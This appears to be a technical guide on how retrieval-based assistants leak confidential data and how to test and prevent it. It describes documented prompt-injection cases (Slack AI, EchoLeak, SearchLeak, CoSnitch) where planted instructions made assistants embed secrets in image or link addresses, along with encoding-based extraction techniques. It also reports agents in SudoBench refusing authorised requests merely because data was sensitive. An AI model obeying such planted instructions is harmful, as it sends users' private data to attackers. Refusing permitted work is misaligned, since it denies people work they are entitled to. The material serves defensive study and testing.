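The interface can send an answer's contents to an outsider even if nobody shares the answer. When an answer includes an image, the reader's browser usually requests it from the address written in the answer. That address can also contain other text, and whoever runs the server receives all of it. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes a similar risk in chat systems such as Slack and Discord, which automatically contact any posted link to show a preview. Applications that post to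 Slack can switch the previews off. If the staff assistant's window loaded every image, $p_o$ could be close to 1, and the company should expect up to four disclosures to somebody outside it.

The staff assistant's model has no tools in any of these cases. It writes text, and a colleague or a browser sends that text elsewhere. An operator who checks only the model's list of tools for ways data can leave will miss the ones that matter most for a text-only assistant.

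### Slack AI and EchoLeak

Researchers have demonstrated such channels in widely used products, including Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages. It searches both public messages and the private ones that the user may see (Willison, 2024, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*). PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* reports a test in which a user had stored an API key in a private channel. The attacker, who could not see that channel, posted an instruction in a public one. When the user asked for the key, Slack AI retrieved both messages and wrote a link whose address contained the key. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server. The answer cited the private message as its source but not the attacker's message.

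Slack first replied that any member of a workspace can search its public channels and that this was "intended behavior". That was true, but permissions were not enough to prevent the disclosure, because the user was entitled to read both messages and retrieving them was correct. Slack's reply did not address the link, which was the route by which data could leave.

Slack (2024) released a patch on 20 August 2024, the day the report became public. It said that the attack required an account in the same workspace and very limited circumstances, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. PromptArmor had also warned, without having tested it, that an outsider could plant an instruction in a file that an employee later uploads, because Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files.

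In January 2025, Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker needed no account and only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to click anything (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question about internal matters, it could put confidential text from the employee's messages or files into the address of an image. The employee's client program loaded the image automatically. Copilot's content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the page may load material, blocked unknown servers but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that passed the request on to the attacker.

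In EchoLeak, the model followed an instruction in an email and combined the email with internal text. The other failures were in ordinary software. A filter missed a form of link that it should have removed, and a trusted service relayed requests to strangers. Fixing either one could have stopped this leak, even if the model had remained just as easy to mislead.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings described a leak that required no login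 and no action by the user, so the exact score matters little to an operator.

EchoLeak's advance was that the victim no longer had to click. PromptArmor had shown the same kind of data theft in Slack AI ten months before EchoLeak became public, so Reddy and Gujral overstate what was new when they call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system.

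### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

The security company Varonis found two Copilot flaws, made public in 2026, that had similar consequences but started differently. The attacker put an instruction in a link to Copilot, and when the victim opened the link, Copilot ran the instruction as if the victim had typed it.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot. The flaw exposed emails, including security codes, and meeting details and files the victim could open. The data again left through an image, which the victim's browser requested before Copilot had finished making the answer safe. A Bing service that Copilot's security policy trusted passed the request on.

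The attack needed three parts, which Varonis separates into one specific to AI and two familiar web flaws. In the AI-specific part, text from a link becomes an instruction. The first web flaw was a race condition, in which a protective step finishes too late. The second was server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to contact an address the outsider chooses.

Even the AI-specific part of SearchLeak resembles an older attack, cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes a website act for a logged-in user who did not intend it. In SearchLeak, the application presented the attacker's text to the model as the user's own request, so little marked it as untrusted. Better instruction-hierarchy training would not have helped much, because the model would still have given the text the same priority as a user's request. Ordinary code could have helped by requiring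 the user to confirm the text before Copilot ran it.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* classes SearchLeak as command injection, a failure to neutralise special elements in a command, and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it. The label fits poorly, since an instruction in plain English has no special characters to remove. The Next Web reported that Microsoft had found no malicious use. It also explained that common protections would have missed the attack, because a filter that checks links by domain would accept one to microsoft.com, and a policy that trusts Bing would allow the request that carried the data.

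EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through a Microsoft service that the security policy trusted. EchoLeak used Teams, and SearchLeak used Bing a year later. Closing the Teams relay had not stopped the interface from contacting addresses the model had written.

CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed mail, files and calendars that the victim had connected to Copilot, and that in one test Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The data left through Copilot's own feature for fetching web pages, so the model had a tool, unlike the staff assistant's model. A related flaw was closer to a planted document, because a web page that Copilot summarised could write an instruction into the user's saved memory, where it would affect later conversations until the user deleted it.

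Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis describes the flaw as a way to take data from enterprises. United Nations University treats it as a problem in the consumer product, and Microsoft lists the affected product as "Copilot Web". The difference matters less if employees connect work accounts to their personal assistants.

| Case | What it could expose | Where the instruction was | What supplied the outward channel | Fix | Known misuse |
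|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Private messages, such as an API key | A public Slack message | A link that the user clicked | Patch, 20 August 2024 | None |
| EchoLeak | Emails and files open to the victim | An email from outside | Automatic image loading, relayed by Teams | Server-side fix, May 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Emails, meetings and files open to the victim | A link to Copilot | Automatic image loading, relayed by Bing | Microsoft reports full mitigation, June 2026 | None |
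| CoSnitch | Connected mail, files and calendars | A link to Copilot | Copilot's web-fetching tool | Patch, 18 August 2026 | None |

The last column offers limited reassurance, because victims would have had little to notice. The answer did not list the planted Slack message among its sources, EchoLeak looked like a broken image, and CoSnitch's request looked like any other page request from Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar problem with ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from the service's own servers, so it might not have appeared in a company's records of its browsers and computers.

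Vendors have the best evidence, but they also have an interest in reporting that nothing happened. The absence of known victims is fairly good evidence against a large campaign, but it would be easy to miss a single careful theft. The demonstrations prove that each leak was possible under the conditions the researchers arranged, but they don't show how often the attack would have worked on an ordinary employee's questions.

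### Willison's three conditions

In June 2025 Willison proposed that a system is exposed to this kind of theft if it combines three things, which he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

The staff assistant meets the first condition because of its personnel chunks and the second because any employee can write a wiki page. It might still meet the second without the wiki, since permission labels record who may read a document, not who wrote it. For example, a job applicant's CV may be in a personnel folder that only six people can open, but it was written by a stranger. An operator who treats restricted folders as trusted content would overlook this risk.

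A model without tools doesn't meet the third condition by itself, because it cannot contact anyone, but the deployment around it may. In Slack AI, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the data left through a link or image in the answer, and a text-only model can write either. Only CoSnitch depended on a tool to send data out. An operator has to check what the chat window does with an answer, and who can open that answer later, to find out whether a text-only assistant meets the third condition.

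Willison's test is meant for theft by an attacker, and it does not cover every disclosure. The employee who asked about sick pay learned of a colleague's absence without any untrusted content or outside connection. A colleague who plants an instruction may not need an outside connection either, because a shared conversation inside the company can be enough. If the staff assistant's window displayed plain text and never contacted an address from an answer, it would not automatically send data to an outside server, but the colleague could still obtain data through a shared conversation.

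## Measuring how much a deployment leaks

The company could have found the staff assistant's leaks before its employees did by asking it employees' questions and checking whether each answer contained anything the employee asking was not allowed to read. Testers need written permission from the owners of the assistant and its documents. They should use a separate copy of the system where they can, because every successful test exposes confidential text to them and records it in their logs.

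### An assessment of the staff assistant

The testers first list the protected items and who may read each one. They should take these permissions from the source folders' access lists, because the labels in the index may be wrong. No user of the staff assistant may read its system prompt, and only six users may read the 300 personnel chunks. The list should also include the support contractor, who never asks the assistant a question but reads the transcripts.

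Testers then plant marker strings, harmless pieces of text that occur nowhere else. If a marker turns up in an answer, the testers know which item it came from. The indexing program splits files into chunks, so every chunk needs its own marker. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes three kinds: 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement, and a string of 16 rare tokens. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) used dummy credentials in six formats, including access keys and database addresses, to check that the results did not depend on one format.

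Random strings cause few false alarms. According to *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), models almost never write them when answering ordinary questions, because the strings have nothing to do with the task. But the strings would miss the staff assistant's leak about sick pay, because a model that summarises the letter will leave out a meaningless code and keep the number of months. The testers therefore also need invented facts, such as a letter granting nine months' sick pay to an employee who doesn't exist.

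Next, the testers should ask questions as each role, signing in with a separate test account for each one, because a permission filter uses the login and not what users say about themselves in the chat. Each attempt needs a new conversation, or text from one answer may carry over into the next. The testers can check whether the application reuses stored answers by asking a question from the personnel account and then repeating it from an ordinary account. They can also restrict a page and keep asking about it to find out how long the index keeps the old permissions.

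Some of the questions should be ordinary, ideally sampled from the logs. Published test sets supply deliberate attempts to extract data. Yang and colleagues' LeakBench has 50 system prompts, 200 leak requests for each of three models, and about 5,000 ordinary questions to check that a protected assistant still works properly. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts six published attacks on document stores into one framework, so testers can run them all against the same system.

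A test that only asks for the secret directly is too easy to pass. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, kept only the 46 system prompts that their models had protected from direct questions. When they presented the request as a formatting task, GPT-4.1-mini disclosed protected content from 44 of the 46 in the most effective format. Leakage also depends on the language of the request. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that blocked extraction attempts in English but still allowed leakage of 7.5% in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

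For every attempt, the testers record the account, the time, the model version, the retrieved chunks and the complete answer. They should count failed calls separately, as Serpa and colleagues did, because counting an error message as a refusal makes the assistant look safer than it is. Then they score each answer against the access list. For example, an answer that mentions the invented nine months is correct for the personnel account but a leak for the ordinary one.

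Testers can see where the protection failed by checking the record of retrieved chunks. In the baseline tests of *PrivacyBench* (2025), a test set for personal assistants, retrieval brought up documents containing secrets 62.80% of the time, but the assistants disclosed secrets in only 15.80% of targeted conversations. Testers who read only the answers would have missed most of the exposure. The disclosure rate also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5-Nano averaged 6.32%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 26.56% on direct questions, so changing models could multiply a company's leaks even if its documents stayed the same.

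### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose the planted letter contains the sentence "Dana Reyes will receive sick pay for nine months instead of three." An employee asks whether anyone has received sick pay for longer than the usual three months. The assistant replies, "Yes. The company is paying Dana through three-quarters of a year of illness, which is triple the usual limit." This reply discloses all the sensitive information in the sentence.

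Exact match checks whether the protected text appears in the answer word for word. It scores this reply as safe and would also miss a translation, or a code that the model gives in two halves, but a positive result is beyond dispute. *CanaryBench* (2026) uses exact match for planted markers and adds a search for anything shaped like an email address, phone number or US postcode. This search can catch personal data that nobody marked, but it doesn't show whether the user was entitled to it.

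ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a protected text $c$ and an answer $r$, its recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\text{LCS}(c, r)|}{|c|}.$$

The sentence about Dana has 12 words, and its longest common subsequence with the reply has two ("Dana" and "of"), so recall is about 0.17. At a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the reply again counts as safe. If the assistant had instead quoted the open policy, "Employees will receive sick pay for three months instead of the statutory minimum," the reply would have shared eight words in the same order with the sentence about Dana. It would have scored 0.67 and counted as a leak, although it disclosed nothing about her.

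ROUGE-L works better on long copied passages. Zhang and colleagues chose recall over the F1 score, which also depends on how much of the answer is copied. If a 900-word answer contains an entire 100-word chunk, recall is 1 but F1 is only 0.2, because the other 800 words lower the score.

Embedding similarity turns both texts into vectors and compares their directions, as retrieval does. The reply about Dana would probably score high against the letter, but the policy sentence probably would too, since it also concerns sick pay. Changing nine months to eight might hardly affect the score. The score also has no natural zero. In one LeakBench result, a judge rated the leaks at 1.14 out of 10 on average, almost the minimum, while the average similarity was 0.33.

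That judge was another language model, GPT-4.1, which compared the attacker's text with the original system prompt and rated the match from 1 to 10. A judge can recognise a paraphrase and would probably rate the reply about Dana highly. But the rating reflects how much of the original the answer reproduces, so an answer that reveals only the password from a two-page prompt could score low, though the password is the most damaging line. Sahu and colleagues had their judge answer only yes or no, counting fragments, paraphrases and encoded text as leaks. This would catch the password, but it doesn't distinguish a fragment from the complete prompt. They also compared a random sample of the judge's verdicts with human labels, as any operator who relies on a judge should.

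For the staff assistant, the best unit to score is probably the single fact. The testers can break the letter into a name, a number of months and a reason, and check whether the answer conveys each one. Liu and colleagues wrote three such questions for each of 192 documents. Using these questions, they found that nearly half the hidden facts could get past a filter that had stopped all long verbatim copying.

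### How the choice of measure changes the result

Two measures can give very different results for the same safeguard. In *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 250 extraction requests to a system that held Enron emails and ran on Llama2-7B. The system retrieved 750 emails, and the table shows how many leaked by each measure.

| Measure | No protection | Emails summarised before the model reads them | Reduction |
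|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | 226 | 170 | 25% |
| ROUGE-L above a threshold | 282 | 51 | 82% |

Summarising probably breaks up long passages but keeps names and short phrases, which would explain the gap. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 82%, but the 25% is more relevant to a company worried about names. The study also counts the requests that caused leaks, but some counts exceed the 250 requests sent, so they are hard to interpret.

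The choice of threshold can also affect the measured leakage. Zhang and colleagues tried ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 and found that most results barely changed, because models tended either to copy whole chunks or to refuse. But for one attack on the Enron emails with the model o4-mini, measured leakage fell from 24.8% to 12.0% as the threshold rose.

Zhang and colleagues split the leakage of a whole store into coverage and trigger rate. Coverage is the number of different chunks the attack retrieves, divided by the most that $N$ queries could retrieve at $k$ chunks each. The trigger rate is the share of queries whose answer leaks at least one chunk. Multiplying the two gives a good approximation of total leakage. For one attack on Gemini 3 Flash, coverage was 87.4% and the trigger rate was 88.5%, which predicts 77% leakage, compared with a measured 72.3%. Other models had similar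 coverage but very different trigger rates, so the differences in leakage between them came mostly from how often the model repeated the retrieved text.

These percentages are shares of $k \times N$, not of the whole store. The Enron collection has 577,401 emails, so even a perfect score on 200 queries would leave almost all of them unread. In a longer run, one attack's coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000, so a leakage rate is hard to interpret without the number of queries.

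### Checking whether a leaked prompt is real

The operator can compare a supposed leak with the original text or check it for a marker placed there beforehand, such as a random code. A case-sensitive code of 16 letters and digits has about $5 \times 10^{28}$ possible values, so a model that prints the right one has not invented it. Outsiders need the developer to confirm the leak. If that isn't possible, they can use the method from Yang and colleagues' survey, which required seven matching runs out of ten, plus human review.

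The reviewers are necessary because repetition filters out some invented details much better than others. If a model inventing its prompt has a 20% chance of producing a particular detail in each run, that detail passes the seven-in-ten test less than once in 1,000 tries. If the chance is 50%, as it might be for a standard opening line, it passes 17% of the time. The test also rejects some genuine leaks. A real prompt with a 60% chance of appearing in each run would pass only 38% of the time, so the survey may have missed applications that leak intermittently.

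The runs have to be separate conversations, because a model can copy its earlier invention within the same conversation. According to *AISPA* (2026), a study of system prompts, people who maintain public collections of leaked prompts repeat their extractions in independent sessions and check that the text makes sense for the product. *Just Ask* (2026) tested the consistency method on Grok 4.1 Fast, whose system prompt xAI had published. The extracted prompt had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the published one and included specific product details. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one prompt, which the model might have seen in training because it was public.

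Two genuine copies of a system prompt can also differ. *AISPA* compares a 102,000-character copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 with a 237,000-character copy that includes the full descriptions of the model's tools. Two copies of the GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26.1%, because people extracted them on different dates with different tools switched on. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check dates and settings before calling either copy a fake.

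### What no leaks in 3,000 attempts means

Suppose the testers make 3,000 attempts and find no leaks. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of causing a leak, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 3,000 attempts produces a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but if it were above 0.1%, this many attempts would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time.

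Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of causing at least one ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts have no more than a 5% chance of causing a leak, testers would need to make about 58,000 attempts without one.

The bound is also looser for each role than for the total. If the testers spread their 3,000 attempts evenly across ten roles, each role gets 300, and the bound for each is about 1%. In the 90-day review, the staff assistant leaked in 70 of 9,000 answers, or 0.8%. A test of 300 questions drawn at random from those logs would have had about a 10% chance of finding no leaks.

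If the test does find leaks, the testers should report a range for the leak rate. With 10 leaks in 200 attempts, the rate is 5% and the 95% interval is 2.7% to 9.0%, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers and had high concerns about the treatment of uncertainty in 72 of them, because those papers gave single figures without intervals or statistical tests.

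All these calculations assume independent attempts, but real attempts often aren't independent. If the testers send 30 questions 100 times each to a model that always gives the same answer to the same text, they have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

An attacker who learns from each answer breaks the assumption in a more dangerous way. The chance of at least one success is then

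$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i),$$

where each $p_i$ depends on what the earlier answers revealed. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance per attempt, but partial answers lead him to a phrasing that works 20% of the time. Ten more attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of 89%. The 63% figure is no upper limit for such a person.

Serpa and colleagues' audit shows that many similar failures can prove little. In the researcher-directed stage, the three most heavily used families of approach took up 1,701 conversations and yielded no codes. Treating those conversations as independent attempts would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the success rate. A different family yielded a code within 51 conversations. The bound from a test applies only to the mix of attempts in that test, not to new approaches.

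One way to deal with this is to count whole campaigns. The company could give each tester a day to get a planted fact out of the assistant, adapting as they go and without seeing the others' notes. If 20 testers all failed, the upper bound would be about 14% per campaign. That is much higher than 0.1% per attempt, but it applies to the event the company cares about, at least for attackers like its testers. Only 11 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed let the attacker adapt over several queries, as these testers would.

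### What a success or a failure proves

Serpa and colleagues treat a printed code as proof that, in at least one conversation under the test's conditions, the model disclosed a secret it had been instructed to protect. They don't treat it as proof that the model would disclose every secret, or that another model from the same company would fail. If a model never printed its code, they conclude only that the attempts made so far had failed. They accept that this suggests better resistance, since the same attempts worked on the other models, but they don't call the model secure.

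No number of failed attempts can prove that an assistant never reveals its prompt, since a single success would disprove it. An operator still needs to know how often leaks occur. One leak is enough to compromise a password in a prompt, because the attacker can keep using it. But when a personnel file leaks only if a rare question retrieves it, the frequency determines how many colleagues are affected.

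A failed attempt is better evidence that a deployment doesn't leak if the testers know that the attempt could have succeeded. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on clinical notes in which the attack scored only 0.009 on ROUGE-L against a system with no defence. A low score with the defence in place was therefore no evidence that the defence worked, because the attack had never worked on that kind of text. Testers can avoid this problem by first running their attempts on a copy of the assistant without safeguards. If that copy doesn't leak, they need better attempts.

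### Test secrets and real personal data

Serpa and colleagues used a meaningless 16-character code, but a system prompt could label the same characters as an API key or a database password. A model might be less likely to reveal a string with such a label, so a test with a meaningless code can overstate the danger. With retrieved documents, the test can easily understate the danger because a diagnosis, unlike a random code, may help to answer someone's question.

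The documents around the secret need to be realistic too. Most of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed used general question-answering collections. The most popular, Natural Questions, appeared in 35 studies, while the Enron emails appeared in 12. A low leakage rate on encyclopedia text like that in Natural Questions may only mean that the text contained little sensitive information.

Testing with invented personnel files avoids disclosing colleagues' data to the testers, which every successful test with real files would do. Invented files are less realistic, but if they have the same format and the same mix of names, dates and diagnoses, they still give the model something relevant to repeat. If the testers have to work in the live store, they should delete the invented files afterwards. Otherwise the assistant may later present invented details to the personnel team as fact.

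## Keeping confidential text out of the model's context

A model can't repeat text from a document it never receives, so a company that finds leaks in testing should first remove whatever confidential text it can from the context. It should then try to make the model less likely to reveal the rest.

### Removing secrets and checking permissions

The first step is to list everything that feeds the context. This is best done by recording the complete text that the application sends to the model for a few test questions, because a design diagram may leave things out. For the staff assistant, the list includes the system prompt, the question, earlier turns and the five chunks. It may also include the employee's name and department, uploaded files, saved answers and the title of each source file. A title such as "Reyes, sick pay extension" reveals most of what the letter says, so an application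 that withholds the text has to withhold the title too.

The next step is to remove credentials and personal data from the system prompt, as OWASP advises. A model without tools can't log in anywhere, so it doesn't need a password. If the assistant needs data from another service, ordinary code can hold the key, fetch the data and give the model only the result. Developers also have to revoke the old key, as they would after a leak. Some instructions are confidential but necessary, such as guidance on drafting dismissal letters. The application can leave these out of the prompt unless one of the six personnel staff is logged in.

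The company then has to move decisions about access out of the prompt and into code. It could write in the prompt that only personnel staff may be told about individual employees, but the model would have to apply that rule itself. *SudoBench* (2026) tested agents on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Even when given information about who had authorised what, Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of the unauthorised requests, and the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out only 60% of the authorised ones. Agents sometimes refused only because the data was sensitive, for instance because it came from HR. An assistant that did this would be of little use to the six people who handle personnel files. Newer models may judge better, but a permission check in code doesn't depend on how someone words a request.

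Using a language model to filter out confidential text doesn't solve the problem. *ARBITER* (2025) used language models to judge what each role could see. Liu and colleagues report that its filter had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89 on 389 queries, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple static filter.

An assistant may also seem to respect permissions only because it failed to find the restricted text. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether memory assistants kept their owners' protected facts from other people. When they did, it was mostly because they didn't have the fact. In the one retrieval system the study audited, the conversation containing the fact was outside the top ten results for 76.7% of the questions. With better search, assistants could disclose the facts in many of those cases.

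Finally, the application has to pass the user's identity from login through to retrieval, so that the database checks the user's rights rather than a service account's. Arceo and Narsing found that such a check cut the share of probes that leaked data between customers from nearly all to none. It also stopped all 90 of their prompt injection attempts. Without the check, 62% to 80% of those attempts had retrieved another customer's data. The wording of an attack made no difference, because the database never returned the restricted text.

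The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the commercial model took three to seven seconds to answer. The check has to run on the server, because a user could modify a program on their own computer to skip it. If the application can't identify the user, it should search only public documents.

### Filtering before or after the search

A permission filter can run after the similarity search has chosen its five chunks, or it can restrict the search to permitted chunks from the start. The table shows both methods for the employee who asked how long sick pay lasts, and adds a seventh chunk to the example.

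| Chunk | Similarity | Filtering afterwards | Filtering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick pay policy | 0.86 | Kept | Returned |
| Letter extending a colleague's sick pay | 0.83 | Removed | Excluded from the search |
| Payroll guide to sick pay | 0.81 | Kept | Returned |
| Note on a colleague's return after surgery | 0.79 | Removed | Excluded from the search |
| Advice for managers on long absences | 0.77 | Kept | Returned |
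| When to send in a doctor's note | 0.76 | Not retrieved | Returned |
| How to report an absence | 0.74 | Not retrieved | Returned |
| **Chunks the model receives** | | **3** | **5** |

Both filters keep the letter out of the context. Filtering afterwards gives the employee a poorer answer, because nothing replaces the two restricted chunks.

Filtering after the search is also riskier if the database sends restricted chunks to the application before the check. The chunks may then end up in a log or in another program that reorders the results, and a single bug can pass them to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls this filter insufficient on its own. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which fetching first and checking later exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That figure measures what the search fetched, not how many answers leaked unauthorised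 text.

But "before" and "after" can mean different things. Row-level security is a database feature that hides rows a user may not read. Liu and colleagues count it as an early check because the restricted text never leaves the database. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a late one because, in its tests, the database ran the similarity search first and then removed the forbidden rows. Such a filter protects the letter but may still return only three chunks. A buyer therefore needs to ask the vendor where the check runs and whether the search continues until it finds five permitted chunks.

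A developer who can only filter afterwards can fetch extra chunks. If the search fetches $\alpha k$ chunks in order to return $k$, it falls short exactly when the restricted share of those chunks exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

as *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) points out. With $\alpha = 2$, the staff assistant would fetch ten chunks and fall short if six or more were restricted. The average share over all questions is a poor guide here, because personnel files cluster around questions about sickness and pay. Fetching 305 chunks would always be enough, because only 300 are restricted.

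### What filtering costs in speed, recall and storage

Large vector databases link similar vectors in a graph, and the search moves from one vector to closer ones while keeping a list of the best candidates. This is faster than comparing the question with every chunk, but it can miss some of the closest ones. Recall is the share of the closest permitted chunks that the search returns.

When many of the candidates are restricted, the search needs a longer list to maintain its recall. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how much longer with an inflation factor,

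$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|I|}{|I \cap D_r|} \right\rceil,$$

where $I$ is the set of chunks in the index, $D_r$ is the set that role $r$ may read, and the brackets mean rounding up. An ordinary employee may read 11,700 of the 12,000 chunks, so $\lambda$ is 2. For a contractor who may read only 240, it is 50. A search that normally keeps 50 candidates would have to keep 2,500 for the contractor.

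Without this adjustment, recall can fall sharply as the store grows. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many chunks as they needed and filtered them afterwards. Recall was 1.000 in a store of 100 chunks, 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. No restricted text got through, but at the largest size the search found almost nothing useful. The data was synthetic, and a real store may do better. Still, a developer who tests a filter only on a small sample could miss the problem.

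Skipping restricted vectors during the search may also cut the links that lead to permitted ones, so the search can miss them. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, ACORN-1, a method of this kind, had a recall below 0.40, while a more elaborate version reached 0.94 to 0.97.

Another solution is to build a separate index for each group, containing only what that group may read. This makes searches fast, but the database has to store a copy of each chunk for every group that shares it. Zhong and colleagues measured this tradeoff with a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. Their system, HoneyBee, copies only the chunks whose duplication saves the most search time.

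| Design | Storage compared with one shared index | Search speed |
|---|---|---|
| One shared index with row-level security | 1 | Slowest when users may read only a small part |
| HoneyBee, on roles arranged as a hierarchy | 1.4 | Up to 6 times faster than the shared index |
| One index for each role | 3.5 to 7 | Usually much faster than the shared index |
| One index for each combination of roles | 3.5 to 408 | Less than twice as fast as one index for each role |

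HoneyBee gained much less when its researchers assigned permissions at random, running 1.3 times as fast with 1.9 times the storage. Han and colleagues later reported that their method, VEDA, was on average 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee with about 10% extra storage. Both groups tested with invented permissions, so a company would need to measure performance with its own.

None of these methods would help the staff assistant much. Han and colleagues kept a single filtered index for users who could read more than 80% of the data, and ordinary employees can read 97.5%. The store of 12,000 chunks is also small enough for the database to compare the question with every permitted chunk, which avoids the loss of recall.

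### What a correct filter still lets through

A filter applies the permissions it receives, even if they are wrong. If a manager has saved a redundancy list in a folder open to all 400 employees, the filter will let any of them retrieve it through the assistant. Few people may ever have opened that folder, but the assistant will find the list as soon as someone asks about job cuts. The company should therefore index only folders that an owner has reviewed and, before releasing the assistant, search the store from an ordinary employee's account for salaries, diagnoses and disciplinary letters.

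Permissions also change after indexing. If each chunk carries its own copy of the access list, restricting a handbook of 60 chunks means correcting 60 records. A developer can instead label each chunk with its document's number and keep the access lists in one table. The developer can also have the system check the five chosen chunks against the source system just before the model reads them. This takes only five lookups and catches any label that has become too permissive since the last indexing run, but a label that has become too strict will still hide a useful page.

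Deletions also take effect late, as ConfusedPilot showed when Copilot kept answering from deleted documents. Many vector databases only hide a deleted chunk and keep its vector until they rebuild the index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that someone with access to the index can turn these vectors back into approximate text. A contractor with a backup copy might be able to do this, though an employee with only a chat window can't. The study's remedy is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key on deletion, which Liu and colleagues report reduced the overlap between recovered and original text from 0.207 to zero.

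A summary can carry restricted information into a file with looser permissions, as when the assistant saves a digest of absence cases on the wiki, where everyone can read it. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) limits a summary's readers to people who may read all of its sources. If six people may read one source and twenty may read another, and four people are on both lists, only those four may read the summary. Where the sources can stay separate, the system writes one summary for each group of readers. If it can't trace the sources, it doesn't save a summary.

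The same paper deals with conversations whose participants have different rights. An item $m$ may enter the context only if

$$V \subseteq A(m),$$

where $V$ is everyone present and $A(m)$ is everyone entitled to read the item. This applies the earlier condition for preventing disclosure to each item before the model runs. If one of the six adds a line manager to her chat, the assistant can no longer retrieve personnel files there. The manager could still read the earlier answers, so the application should hide them or start a new conversation.

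Liu tested the rule on 10,000 simulated histories of private and group conversations. With the rule, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item, while a search that ignored the participants put forbidden items in 82% of its contexts. Liu deliberately included similar facts about other people in the histories, so the 82% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The rule also raised recall by 0.30, because forbidden facts no longer took up places in the top five results.

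The application can save each answer with a list of the people who may read every chunk the model was given to write it. It can then use this list to decide who may open a shared link to the answer or receive a stored copy. The drawback is that a restricted chunk limits who can read the answer even if the model ignored that chunk. Such a list does not prevent the inference described earlier, which combines an office calendar and a cover rota, because everyone may read both.

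### One store for each customer or one for all

A supplier with 50 customers can give each one a separate store or put everything in one store with a filter. The storage multiples in the table above are of little use for this choice, because they arise from the many documents that roles within one organisation share. Different companies share almost no documents, so 50 separate stores hold about as much text as one shared store. The extra cost comes from running, updating and backing up 50 databases.

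Customers can still share a model, as long as the application builds each context from only one customer's data. Arceo and Narsing calculate that with 50 customers and two models, giving each customer separate copies would require 100 installations instead of two.

In a shared store, one query without its filter can return text from any of the 50 companies. With separate stores, a forgotten filter doesn't expose one customer's documents to another, but connecting a user to the wrong store exposes all of another company's documents. Separate stores are easier to check because the tester has to verify one connection instead of every query. They are the safer choice where customers' data is sensitive and the supplier can handle the administration.

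A company can also combine the designs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an insurer that filters first, then rechecks the results, and keeps its most restricted documents in a separate part of the store. The staff assistant could do the same by moving its 300 personnel chunks into a second store that only the six can search. A filter bug in the main store would then expose no personnel files. The six could also use a version of the assistant that leaves out wiki pages, where a colleague could most easily plant an instruction.

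### Differentially private retrieval

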